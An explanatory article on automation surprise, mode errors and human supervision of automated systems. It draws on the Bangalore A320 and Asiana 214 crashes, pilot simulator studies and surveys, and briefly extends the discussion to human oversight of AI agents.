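# Automation surprise and the "token human" in teams that operate AI systems

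## Supervising an automated system: roles, modes and loops

Many machines, such as a car's cruise control, respond differently to the same action depending on a setting that the user may have forgotten. One rainy night Asaf Degani, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), was driving in slow highway traffic and set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour. The rain stopped, the traffic sped up, and he pressed the gas pedal to keep pace at 60. By the time he reached his exit, some ten miles later, he had forgotten that the cruise control was still engaged, and no indicator in the car showed it. He lifted his foot to let the car slow down on the ramp. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control cut in, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which happened to be empty. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're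 In?*, used the incident to show that a problem well known from airline cockpits also occurs in everyday products.

An automation surprise is an action, or a failure to act, by an automated system that its human supervisor did not expect. Pilots tend to describe the experience in questions, and *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists several, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A related term, token human, is a critical label for a person who is formally responsible for overseeing a machine's decisions but has no real influence on them. Both terms describe problems that can arise when a person is responsible for work that a machine does.

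### From operating to supervising

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop under the US National Research Council, describes human operators who set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, occasionally adjust it and receive information from it, while the computer itself "closes a control loop". Closing a control loop means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target, acting to reduce the difference, and measuring again. A driver without cruise control does this with eyes and foot. With cruise control, the car does it with a speed sensor and the throttle, and the driver only sets the target speed.

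The workshop's members were thinking of power plants, aircraft and military command centres. They dated the operator's new role to roughly the previous ten years and admitted that engineers were still "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person directs a computer-controlled process. They also pointed out that human error persists after the change, but shifts from operating the controls to deciding what the machine should do.

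In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop, names six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A pilot using an autopilot plans by choosing a route and an altitude, programs by entering them, and monitors by checking that the aircraft follows them. If it doesn't, the pilot has to work out why, then correct the settings or take the controls. Very little of this is visible from outside. Because the aircraft flies on as before, pilots who stop monitoring may notice nothing for hours, while drivers who stop steering find out within seconds.

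### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating routine work can leave operators less prepared for the difficult work that remains. The paper is mainly about process plants, where a computer keeps the process steady and an operator watches for trouble. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include rare and difficult tasks, above all taking over when the automatic control has failed. Yet operators learn to handle a plant by handling it. Physical skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has only been watching may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. Knowledge of the plant also fades, as does the feel for its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes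 before taking over to build up that feel, but an emergency allows no such time. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator has to take over, so the task requires more skill than on an average day.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Some managers make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but operators can copy down readings without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision as it is made. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator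 can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and the company bought the computer in the belief that human judgement was not good enough.

The paper presents an argument and reports no experiment, and Bainbridge noted some of the argument's limits. Operators get plenty of practice where alarms are frequent, and a plant that can shut down simply and cheaply can do so automatically. The difficulty is worst in a reliable system that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in flight. This led her to a last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the largest investment in training people. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines irony in her sense as a solution that makes its problem bigger, and applies the idea to training, procedures and design as well as to automation.

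Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants relied on skills that their successors would not have. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this concern to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or browser. They argue that someone who learns a job with an agent always at hand may never acquire the knowledge needed to check the agent's work.

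### Modes, mental models and mode awareness

A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to a given input. Andre and Degani's simplest example is a universal remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A man watching a film has pressed the VCR button and then "play". The telephone rings, he presses "mute", and nothing happens, because "mute" is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. He has made a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. The remote has no display to show its mode, and its buttons look the same whichever one he pressed last, so he has to remember the mode himself. Manufacturers build devices this way so that a few buttons can serve many functions, but what a button does then depends on the mode.

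An aircraft's mode can be harder to recognise from what the aircraft is doing. Many autopilots can climb in either of two modes. In vertical speed mode, the pilot sets a rate of climb, say 700 feet per minute, and the autopilot holds it. In airspeed mode, the pilot sets a speed through the air, and the autopilot holds that speed while the aircraft climbs as fast as the engine allows. Both modes work by tilting the nose up or down, and the two climbs can look much alike near the ground, where the engine has power to spare.

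An ordinary piston engine, however, loses power as the air gets thinner. In airspeed mode, the autopilot then lowers the nose a little to hold the speed, so the climb slows. In vertical speed mode, it raises the nose to hold the rate of climb, and the airspeed gradually falls. PilotWorkshops' *Pilot's tip of the week* describes this sequence for pilots of light aircraft. Some autopilots sound a warning at a minimum speed, but others raise the nose so high that the aircraft risks a stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also warns that an aircraft will fly itself into a stall if the pilot commands a faster climb than its engine can support. This can happen without any malfunction, because the autopilot holds whichever the pilot selected, airspeed or rate of climb, and lets the other change.

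Either the operator or the system can change the mode. Degani pressed a button to engage his cruise control, but the car's own logic triggered the return to automatic driving at 40. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, distinguishes adaptable automation, in which the operator decides how much of a task the machine does, from adaptive automation, in which the system decides. The main advantage of adaptable automation is that operators can prepare for changes they make themselves. The drawback is that they may have no attention left for changing settings in a busy moment.

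A supervisor predicts what a machine will do using a mental model, their beliefs about how it works. A pilot's model of an autopilot might include the rule that vertical speed mode does not protect airspeed. Mental models can be wrong or incomplete, and a model that is right for one machine may be wrong for another. The FAA cautions that two otherwise identical aircraft can have autopilots with very different capabilities.

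Mode awareness is a supervisor's ability to track which mode a system is in and to anticipate what it will do next. It requires a good mental model, but a good model is not enough. Andre and Degani reasoned that to predict a machine's next move, a person needs an accurate model of its states and what moves it between them, must sense the events that cause those changes, and must be able to tell which state the machine is in now. They compared two situations with cruise control. In the first, the cruise control is on but the driver has set no speed, so the car keeps slowing when the driver lifts their foot off the pedal. In the second, the driver has set 40 and is overriding it with the pedal. When the driver lifts their foot, the car slows to 40 and then keeps going by itself. The switches are in the same position in both situations, so a driver who understood the system perfectly but did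 not remember pressing the button ten miles back could not tell from the controls what the car would do.

Displays are meant to fill that gap, but they help only if the pilot keeps looking at them. The FAA instructs pilots to use the annunciator panel, which lists the active modes, to confirm every mode they engage, and to keep checking the panel along with the flight instruments.

### In the loop and on the loop

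Supervisory roles differ in how much the machine can do without a person. A human in the loop must give approval or input before the machine's decision takes effect. A human on the loop watches the machine act on its own and can step in.

When a person in the loop does nothing, the system waits. A loan that needs an officer's signature, for example, is not paid out while the officer is at lunch. A system with a person on the loop carries on without them, as an autopilot does while the pilot looks out of the window. The danger of inattention in the loop is therefore that someone signs a file without reading it, while on the loop it is that they intervene late or not at all.

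Speed often determines the choice, because a machine that waits for approval can act no faster than the person approving. The National Academies' committee cites cybersecurity as a field where an AI system may have to act before anyone could approve the action, which leaves people on the loop. The committee expects them to be attending to other things during normal operation but wants their full attention when something unusual happens, which puts them in almost the same position as Bainbridge's plant operator.

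The distinction is worded most exactly in debates about autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a human command. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), written with a Harvard law clinic, describes a human-on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under an operator with "the power to intervene and terminate engagements". The US Defense Department calls this a human-supervised autonomous weapon system. A weapon that needs no human input is out of the loop. In 2012, Human Rights Watch had already counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged their supervision too limited to matter. By that reasoning, whether a weapon is meaningfully supervised depends more on what the supervisor could actually stop than on the supervisor's place in a diagram.

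"Human in the loop" is now a general phrase for people who oversee AI, and Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three separate traditions: aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation, the human is a supervisor who must prevent unintended harm while a machine does the work. In the weapons debate, the human must authorise a consequential act. In machine learning, the human labels data or corrects a model's outputs so that developers can train the model further. This person provides information but has no duty to stop anything. Partly for this reason, two organisations can both promise a human in the loop and mean quite different jobs.

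With AI agents, one person can do all three jobs, sometimes in a single click. Suppose a coding agent asks its user for permission to delete a folder. The user's answer should catch any mistake, but it also authorises the deletion, and the developer may later use it as training data. A hurried "yes" authorises the deletion without checking it, and if it enters the training data, it counts in favour of a request that nobody examined. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". They add that the overseer of an agent is usually also its user, so the person meant to slow the agent down is also waiting for it to finish.

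## How an automation surprise happens

When Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings defined automation surprises in 1997, they included failures to act as well as actions. For example, an aircraft may fly straight through the altitude where its pilots expected it to level off, putting it at risk of a collision. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who studied early computerised cockpits, had already recorded pilots asking what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, added the question of how the system got into its current mode. Cockpit displays of the time mostly showed only the current mode, so pilots had to work out what had caused it and what would follow.

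### From trigger to recovery

In Woods and Sarter's account, an automation surprise begins with a trigger, such as a wrong entry or a mode change that nobody asked for. The trigger creates a gap between what the crew expects the system to do and what it will do. For a while the gap has no visible effect, since an aircraft descending towards 3,000 feet looks the same whether or not it is going to stop there. Crews usually discover the gap when the aircraft does something odd, and seldom from the system's status displays. They then have to recover in whatever time remains.

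Pilots' reports support this account. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of voluntary safety reports for airline flights in 2012 and found 234 in which the automatic flight system had surprised the crew. In 149 of them (64 per cent), the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed anything. In another 21, the crew caught an unexpected control movement before it had much effect. Only ten crews reported the mode change itself as the surprise. Air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in a fifth of all cases, and they noticed it first in 63 per cent of the cases where the aircraft left its planned course. These shares probably overstate late discovery, because a pilot who notices a wrong mode and corrects it within seconds has little reason to file a report.

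An example with invented numbers shows how late discovery reduces the time pilots have to understand a problem. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 feet per second over hills that rise to 2,000 feet, and its pilots expect it to level off at 3,000 feet. At 4,000 feet, the autopilot drops out of the mode that would have levelled it, so the aircraft will reach the hills in 100 seconds. A safe pull-up takes 20 seconds from the moment the pilots decide on it. Pilots who see the mode change on the display at once therefore have 80 seconds to work out what has happened. If they notice only when the aircraft passes 3,000 feet, they have 30 seconds.

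Pilots who wait for odd behaviour will see none for the first 50 seconds, because the aircraft descends exactly as planned until it reaches 3,000 feet. If they need another 10 seconds to be sure that it isn't levelling off, 60 seconds will have passed. After setting aside 20 seconds for the pull-up, they have 20 left to think, a quarter of what the first crew had.

That time is also hard to use well. Under what Woods and Sarter call the "escalation principle", the worse the trouble, the more a crew has to monitor, communicate and look up, so a clumsy computer interface takes the most attention when the crew has the least to spare. Crews can sometimes recover without switching everything off. Among the crews in Trippe and Mauro's reports who were using some automation when the surprise came, 45 per cent switched to manual control and the rest recovered with automation still engaged.

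### Three factors that make surprises likely

Woods and Sarter found that surprise is most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Early autopilots changed mode only when a pilot did something, so the pilot had a reason to look at the result. Later systems also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or when they detect that the pilot is about to put the aircraft in an unsafe condition. Even a pilot's own instruction may take effect long after it is given. Trippe and Mauro found that 55 per cent of the surprises came during arrival and approach and only 13 per cent during cruise. They suggest that some problems lie dormant until pilots start using the automation heavily to comply with controllers' instructions. Pilots also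 make new entries and new mistakes at that stage.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe looked for gaps in mental models by asking airline pilots to explain surprising events described in writing. They analysed answers from 178 pilots. In one scenario, an aircraft is climbing to a newly assigned altitude and has just begun altitude capture, the phase in which it prepares to level off. A controller then assigns a lower altitude that the aircraft has already passed. The pilot enters it, but the aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off, because the system no longer responds to the new setting once it is in capture mode. Of the 89 pilots who received this scenario, 49 per cent gave only acceptable explanations and 42 per cent gave no acceptable explanation.

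The pilots did much better, at 83 per cent, when the aircraft overshot a radio beam after turning too sharply, a mistake a person flying by hand could make for the same reason. They did worst, at 21 per cent, on a programmed descent that missed its altitude targets because of calculations hidden inside the flight computer. Neither rank nor flying hours predicted who would do well. Some wrong answers may have come from pilots whose own aircraft worked differently, since the researchers told them the scenarios might not apply to their type. On the other hand, the pilots answered on paper, without having to fly at the same time.

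Woods and Sarter distinguish feedback that is merely available from feedback that is observable, meaning that a busy person can easily see its significance. Data about which modes are active is available to the pilot because a few letters on the main flight display show it. But one pilot told them that changes "can always sneak in unless you stare at it". Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may hold the aircraft level by correcting harder and harder, until it can correct no further and the crew suddenly takes over an aircraft that is difficult to fly. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned the effort, or the captain would have seen it.

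Each of the three factors is often harmless alone. Pilots who have just given an instruction know to look for its effect, and pilots with a good mental model can predict a change that the display barely shows. A clear display can correct a false belief before it does any damage. Surprises happen when all of these checks fail together.

### Mode errors, indirect mode changes and failures to intervene

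Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit where mode errors are easy to make because pilots use the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same there as a descent of 2.5 degrees, and the active mode determines how the system interprets the entry. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who enters that angle while the system is in vertical speed mode descends about four times as fast as intended.

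An indirect mode change is a mode change that no one directly commanded. The system's own logic may trigger it, or a sensed condition, or an input that the pilot made for another purpose. It can happen without anyone making a mistake. For example, an autopilot that starts levelling off as it nears the chosen altitude is doing what its pilots want. But the change also alters what the pilots' next input will do, so an ordinary action can become a mode error.

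Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, where losing track of the mode does no harm until the next keystroke. An aircraft keeps moving, so a pilot who has lost track of the mode can also go wrong by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods therefore add errors of omission, or failures to intervene, to the errors of commission that the earlier work described. An omission is harder to notice because there is no single moment when someone does something wrong. Having two pilots can add to the difficulty, since either can change the settings without the other's agreement.

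### Bangalore, 1990

On 14 February 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. The weather was good and the aircraft had no known defect. The aircraft carried 139 passengers and 7 crew, according to the FAA's *Indian Airlines Flight 605, VT-EPN*. The captain, in the left seat, was flying the first of ten route checks he needed to qualify for command, and a check pilot sat on the right.

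In the A320's vertical speed mode, the pilot chooses a rate of descent and the autothrust adjusts engine power to hold the chosen airspeed. In OPEN DESCENT mode, the engines stay at idle, and the aircraft holds its airspeed only if the autopilot or the pilot keeps the nose low enough. This mode suits a long descent from cruising height but is dangerous close to the ground, because the aircraft loses airspeed if the pilot raises the nose, and the engines do not make up for it.

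Sarter and Woods list three ways into this mode:

- The pilot sets a lower altitude and pulls the altitude knob.
- The pilot pulls the speed knob while the aircraft is in a mode called EXPEDITE.
- The pilot sets a lower altitude while the aircraft is capturing the previous one.

Sarter and Woods concluded that the third, which needs no pull and no separate choice of mode, contributed to the crash. In their account, the pilot cannot have realised that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude and therefore in the capture phase, so he did not expect a mode change or look for one. The crew discovered the mode 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

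Their source was a magazine article from June 1990. The Indian government received its court of inquiry's report that December, and the flight recorder data differ from the article's account. The timeline below follows Bhat (1990), *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*, and shows the time remaining before the aircraft first touched the ground.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
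|---|---|
| 38 | Altitude capture begins at 3,358 feet above sea level |
| 36 | The captain asks for a descent of 700 feet per minute; the check pilot answers "Missed approach is...", and a radio message drowns out the rest |
| 35 | The autothrust stops holding speed and the engines go to idle |
| 25 | An automatic voice calls "three hundred"; the check pilot remarks that the aircraft is in idle open descent; speed is 7 knots below target |
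| 22 | The check pilot suggests switching off the flight directors |
| 21 | The captain switches off his own |
| 18 | The check pilot points out that his is still on |
| 15 | The voice calls "two hundred" |
| 11 | The check pilot asks whether the autopilot is still on |
| 10 | Last moment at which full thrust would have prevented the crash |
| 8 | The captain says "Hey, we are going down", at 136 feet above the ground and 109 knots |
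| 6 | An automatic protection commands full thrust |

The mode had gone unnoticed for 10 seconds when the check pilot named it, 25 seconds before impact. The crew could still have saved the aircraft during the next 15 seconds.

The 200-foot condition also needs correcting. The pilots had selected an altitude of about 3,270 to 3,300 feet, so capture began less than 100 feet above it. Mauro and colleagues explain that the height at which capture starts differs from flight to flight because it depends on the aircraft's energy, which comes from its speed and height, so pilots have no single number to learn.

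Both autopilots were off, so Sarter and Woods were wrong to suppose that the automation dived to hold the selected speed. The captain was flying by hand and raising the nose to stay on the approach path, and the speed fell from 132 knots to 106 in 26 seconds. The flight directors, which draw steering bars on the display, would have guided him to lower the nose. Ten months earlier, a bulletin in the A320's operating manual had warned that a pilot on a visual approach might ignore the bars and lose speed in this way.

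The check pilot identified the mode with time to spare, apparently from the display, which makes Bangalore an exception to the usual pattern. Only the aircraft's behaviour, 17 seconds later, made the captain realise that it was losing speed and height. In between, according to Bhat, the pilots searched for the reason for the mode when they should have pushed the thrust levers forward. The check pilot's remedy could have worked, since the autothrust returns to holding speed once the autopilots and both flight directors are off, but one flight director stayed on and the engines stayed at idle. The court thought that one of the pilots had probably tried to switch off that flight director and that it had not responded. According to an analysis printed in the same report, the check pilot never pressed the button, because if he had, he would have looked for the result and commented on the failure.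 On either version, the crash followed from what the crew did not do, as the court said.

The pilots got poor feedback from the aircraft. The *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022), from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, reproduces the court's findings with the government's comments. The court found that the aircraft gives no warning when the autothrust takes the engines to idle during an approach. The display showed the mode in green, not red, although it was dangerous so near the ground. The A320's thrust levers also stay still while the autothrust changes engine power, so the pilots could neither see nor feel the reduction. However, the court called the speed display "excellent".

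How the lower altitude was selected remains in dispute because the flight recorder did not store the control panel settings. The government thought that when the captain asked for 700 feet per minute, the check pilot had most likely turned the neighbouring altitude knob to 700 feet by mistake. One pilot testified to having made the same mistake. Airbus proposed that the check pilot had begun to dial in 6,000 feet, the altitude to which the aircraft would climb if it abandoned the landing. In Airbus's account, he then realised that this would start a climb during capture and turned the knob back too far, which would explain his unfinished sentence and a brief rise in commanded thrust. A third theory, that a computer fault had reset the altitude to 100 feet, fitted the timing badly because the mode had changed about eight seconds before the supposed fault. The court concluded that it could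 not identify the cause.

The first two theories imply different kinds of surprise. If the check pilot turned the wrong knob, he may not have been thinking about altitude capture at all. If Airbus was right, he knew the aircraft was in capture but understood only half of the rule, and he was surprised by the other half as he corrected himself.

### Asiana 214

A similar loss of speed control occurred at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, when Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2014 that the aircraft was too high on its approach, and that the pilot flying selected a mode he expected to bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the altitude set on the control panel was higher than its own. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust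 levers back to idle, and the automatic throttle switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed this.

The pilot flying had used the controls himself but had not intended the side effect. The board included the crew's mismanagement of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed in the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automatic systems and their inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training.

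### Searching for surprises with state machines

Designers can look for some surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes both the machine and the operator's mental model as state machines, which are sets of states with rules that give the next state for each input. A program called a model checker then runs both state machines on the same inputs and searches for a sequence after which they disagree.

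In a simplified example based on the transition at Bangalore, the machine has three states: vertical speed, altitude capture and open descent. The engines hold the speed in the first two and idle in the third. A hypothetical pilot's mental model has only two states, "engines hold speed" and "engines idle", and the pilot believes that only pulling the altitude knob leads from one to the other. The machine and the mental model both start with the engines holding speed.

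| Input | Machine | Pilot's mental model | Do they agree about the engines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vertical speed | Engines hold speed | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the selected altitude | Altitude capture | Engines hold speed | Yes |
| The pilot dials in a lower altitude | Open descent | Engines hold speed | No |

After the first input, the pilot is already wrong about the mode, but the error has no practical effect until the second input. The order of the inputs also matters. If the pilot dials in a lower altitude while the machine is still in vertical speed mode, the mode does not change, and the aircraft can later begin to capture the new altitude with its engines still holding speed. A tester who tried the altitude knob only in vertical speed mode would find nothing wrong.

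In its general form, the search tracks pairs (*s*, *t*), where *s* is the machine's state and *t* is the state in the mental model. An input *a* takes the machine to *δ(s, a)* and the mental model to *γ(t, a)*. Starting from the initial pair, the program applies every possible input, records each new pair, and repeats the process from each new pair until no more appear. It reports any pair in which the two states differ on something that matters, which here is whether the engines are holding the speed. Three machine states and two mental states allow at most six pairs, which a person could check by hand. A real flight system has far too many, so a model checker does the same work automatically.

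Rushby suggests getting the mental model from human-factors experts or deriving it from training materials, and treats each disagreement as a place to consider changing the design, the training or the procedures. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, apply the approach to cockpit automation. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and the control theorist Michael Heymann also ask whether the display gives operators enough information to carry out a given task without ambiguity. In the Bangalore example, a designer could remove the direct route from capture to open descent. Alternatively, an instructor could teach pilots about the capture state, but a pilot who doesn't notice when capture begins won't update their mental model, and the disagreement will return.

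The method finds disagreements only with mental models that somebody has written down, and a particular pilot on a particular day may believe something else. It also cannot tell how likely a sequence is, or whether a tired person will read the display. A plain state machine has no clock, so it treats a one-second disagreement the same as a one-minute one. At Bangalore, the check pilot was right about the mode from 25 seconds before impact, so a search for disagreements about the mode would have found nothing further. Yet the crew had another 15 seconds in which they could have saved the aircraft. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation of pilots and aircraft over time, to use the strengths of each.

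### Human error, over-automation or failed coordination

Designers who heard about such cases often told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. Woods and Sarter quote La Burthe, who in 1997 attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" partly to clear misuse of automation. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes the same reaction in industry, transport and medicine, where people with a stake in a system blame unreliable individuals for undermining something that otherwise worked.

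The case for human error at Bangalore was serious, because any pilot is supposed to watch the speed on final approach, whatever the engines are doing and whoever set the altitude. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation rejected the court's suggestion that pilots' training had overlooked the danger of open descent. It replied that aircraft normally descend from cruise in this mode and that pilots learn to watch their speed when they reach the approach. It also noted that a conference of A320 operators had supported thrust levers that do not move. The government put the failure to monitor speed first in its own wording of the probable cause.

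The opposite diagnosis is over-automation, the view that the machine has taken over too much. Thrust levers that moved might well have alerted the Bangalore crew, but an automatic system can move the levers as it changes the power. This is therefore an argument for better feedback, and not necessarily for less automation. The aircraft's automatic protection also commanded full thrust before the crew did, though too late.

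Woods and Sarter reject both diagnoses and describe these accidents as failures of coordination between people and machines. They argue that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. They also refuse to replace pilot error with designer error, because an accident has several contributors, each necessary and none sufficient alone. This view's weakness is that it fits almost any accident. It can lead investigators to examine the whole system without showing them which part to change first, and it is little help to a court that has to decide who was responsible.

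Trippe and Mauro's reports suggest why the argument persists. Of the 213 surprises with an identified trigger, 140, or about two thirds, began with a pilot's mistake in operating the automation. But in 73 of those 140, the pilot was trying to follow an air traffic controller's instruction, and in about 28 more the pilot was dealing with an equipment problem. Neither was true in the remaining cases, which number about 39, or 18 per cent of the 213. An investigator who looks only at the last human action will therefore find pilot error more than three times as often as one who also looks at what led to it.

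The court faulted the crew in the Bangalore crash for failing to act, but it also recommended replacing the vertical speed knob with a wheel that turns up and down, so that pilots would not confuse it with the altitude knob. After the crash, Airbus modified the A320 so that it returns to holding speed if it becomes too slow on final approach.

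## What studies of pilots found

An accident investigation can establish how one crew lost track of a system, but not how many other pilots would have done the same. Researchers have tried to find out by giving groups of pilots the same problems in a simulator and by surveying pilots about what happens to them at work. Simulator studies give exact results on problems the researchers chose in advance. Surveys cover ordinary flying but depend on what pilots noticed and still remember.

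### Twenty pilots on the Boeing 737-300

Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots and watched them train, then designed a simulated flight to provoke the difficulties they had found, since these could take a long time to arise by chance. Twenty airline pilots each flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in about 60 minutes, with the simulator sped up during quiet stretches. Fourteen had experience on the Boeing 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the type and had never flown a computerised aircraft in airline service.

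An instructor sat beside each pilot and played the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer behind them introduced failures and noted what the pilot did. The researchers created some situations in the simulator and asked about others during quiet moments, such as what the pilot would do if a certain system failed. Most of the tests concerned the flight management system, the computer that can fly a whole programmed route or hold single targets such as a speed or altitude.

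Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route, building a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. More than 14 had trouble with each of these seven tasks:

- aborting a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on
- predicting the mode displays during the takeoff run
- predicting when the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available
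- leaving the approach mode after the aircraft has locked on to the runway's radio beams
- explaining how the aircraft controls its speed in two kinds of programmed descent
- saying where each of those descents ends
- describing what follows if the aircraft loses the glideslope, the beam that guides its descent, above or below 1,500 feet

The takeoff problem depends on a mode change at 64 knots. To begin the takeoff, the pilot pushes the thrust levers part of the way and presses a button, and the autothrottle moves them on to takeoff thrust. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle will advance the levers again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots it enters a hold mode, in which the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Pulling the levers back and braking at 80 knots will therefore stop the aircraft as intended, but at 40 knots a pilot who has not disconnected the autothrottle may be braking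 while the engines return to takeoff thrust.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort at 40 knots, and stressed the speed. Sixteen said they would pull the levers back, use reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would also disconnect it, three of the 16 realised what they had missed. Two more were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, "just in case". Only four of the 20 pilots had included the step from the start. One of them thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it prevented, so only three gave both the right action and the right reason.

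Sarter and Woods describe this as a problem of inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person can recite but does not use when a situation calls for it. Seven pilots would have known to disconnect the autothrottle if asked about it directly, but only four mentioned it when asked about the takeoff. The other three remembered when prompted, but nobody would have prompted them in a real aborted takeoff. Sarter and Woods concluded that training should teach facts about the system in the situations where pilots will need them.

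Leaving the approach mode could be just as urgent, for instance if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft. Only three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode, which it does not. Five thought it was enough to switch off either the autopilot or the flight directors, when the system requires both. A pilot who tried either of these methods in flight would lose time finding out that it had failed.

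The glideslope failure tested whether pilots would notice something missing. At about 3,000 feet the researchers cut the signal, which removed the glideslope indicator and steering bars from the main display while the aircraft continued down at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time them exactly, but an aircraft descending at a typical 700 feet per minute descends 3,000 feet in a little over four minutes.

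Experience helped in some areas. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew that the system switches to another mode to protect the airspeed if a pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, but none of the six trainees did. Five of the trainees at least once entered a new target and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it. Only two of the experienced pilots did this, once each. But the two groups did not differ much on most of the tests, including the aborted takeoff.

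A likely reason is that pilots in regular service rarely meet the situations that would expose a misunderstanding. Some training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation from Boeing's human-factors group, lists reasons why learning in service is hard. The aircraft gives too little feedback about what its automation is doing, there is no teacher in the cockpit, and a complex system can seem to behave inconsistently even when it is following its rules.

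Twenty pilots are too few for precise percentages. Sixteen of them left out the autothrottle, which would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent even if the pilots had been a random sample, and they were volunteers. They also described the aborted takeoff without performing it. Some might have felt the levers move and held them back, though Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the movement would be ready for it. Most importantly, the researchers chose tasks they expected to be difficult. The results show that most of these pilots, including pilots with years of experience, had gaps in their knowledge, but not how often such gaps cause trouble on ordinary flights.

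The 737-300 was an early computerised airliner, so later designs might have removed the problem. A full-mission simulation, in which pilots flew a complete flight with its normal duties, tested this on the Airbus A320, one of the most highly automated airliners of its day. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. When the system did something undesirable, pilots also appeared to step in late, or not at all, more often than before, as would be expected with an aircraft that needs fewer instructions from them.

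### How often surprises happen in ordinary flying

The best figures from routine operations come from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who flew aircraft including the Boeing 737NG and 777, the Airbus A330 and the Embraer 170/190. De Boer and Hurts (2017) used the survey to estimate, in *Automation surprise*, that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. The median pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights.

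Most of these events were minor. One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot understood why this happens, but wrote that for "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". In about nine cases out of ten, the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. Only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. A pilot who has three surprises a year, a tenth of which affect the flight, would have an event worth reporting about once every three years. De Boer and Hurts put the interval at one to three years.

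Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours. De Boer and Hurts concluded that these surprises reflect the complexity of the system and its interface more than errors in pilots' thinking.

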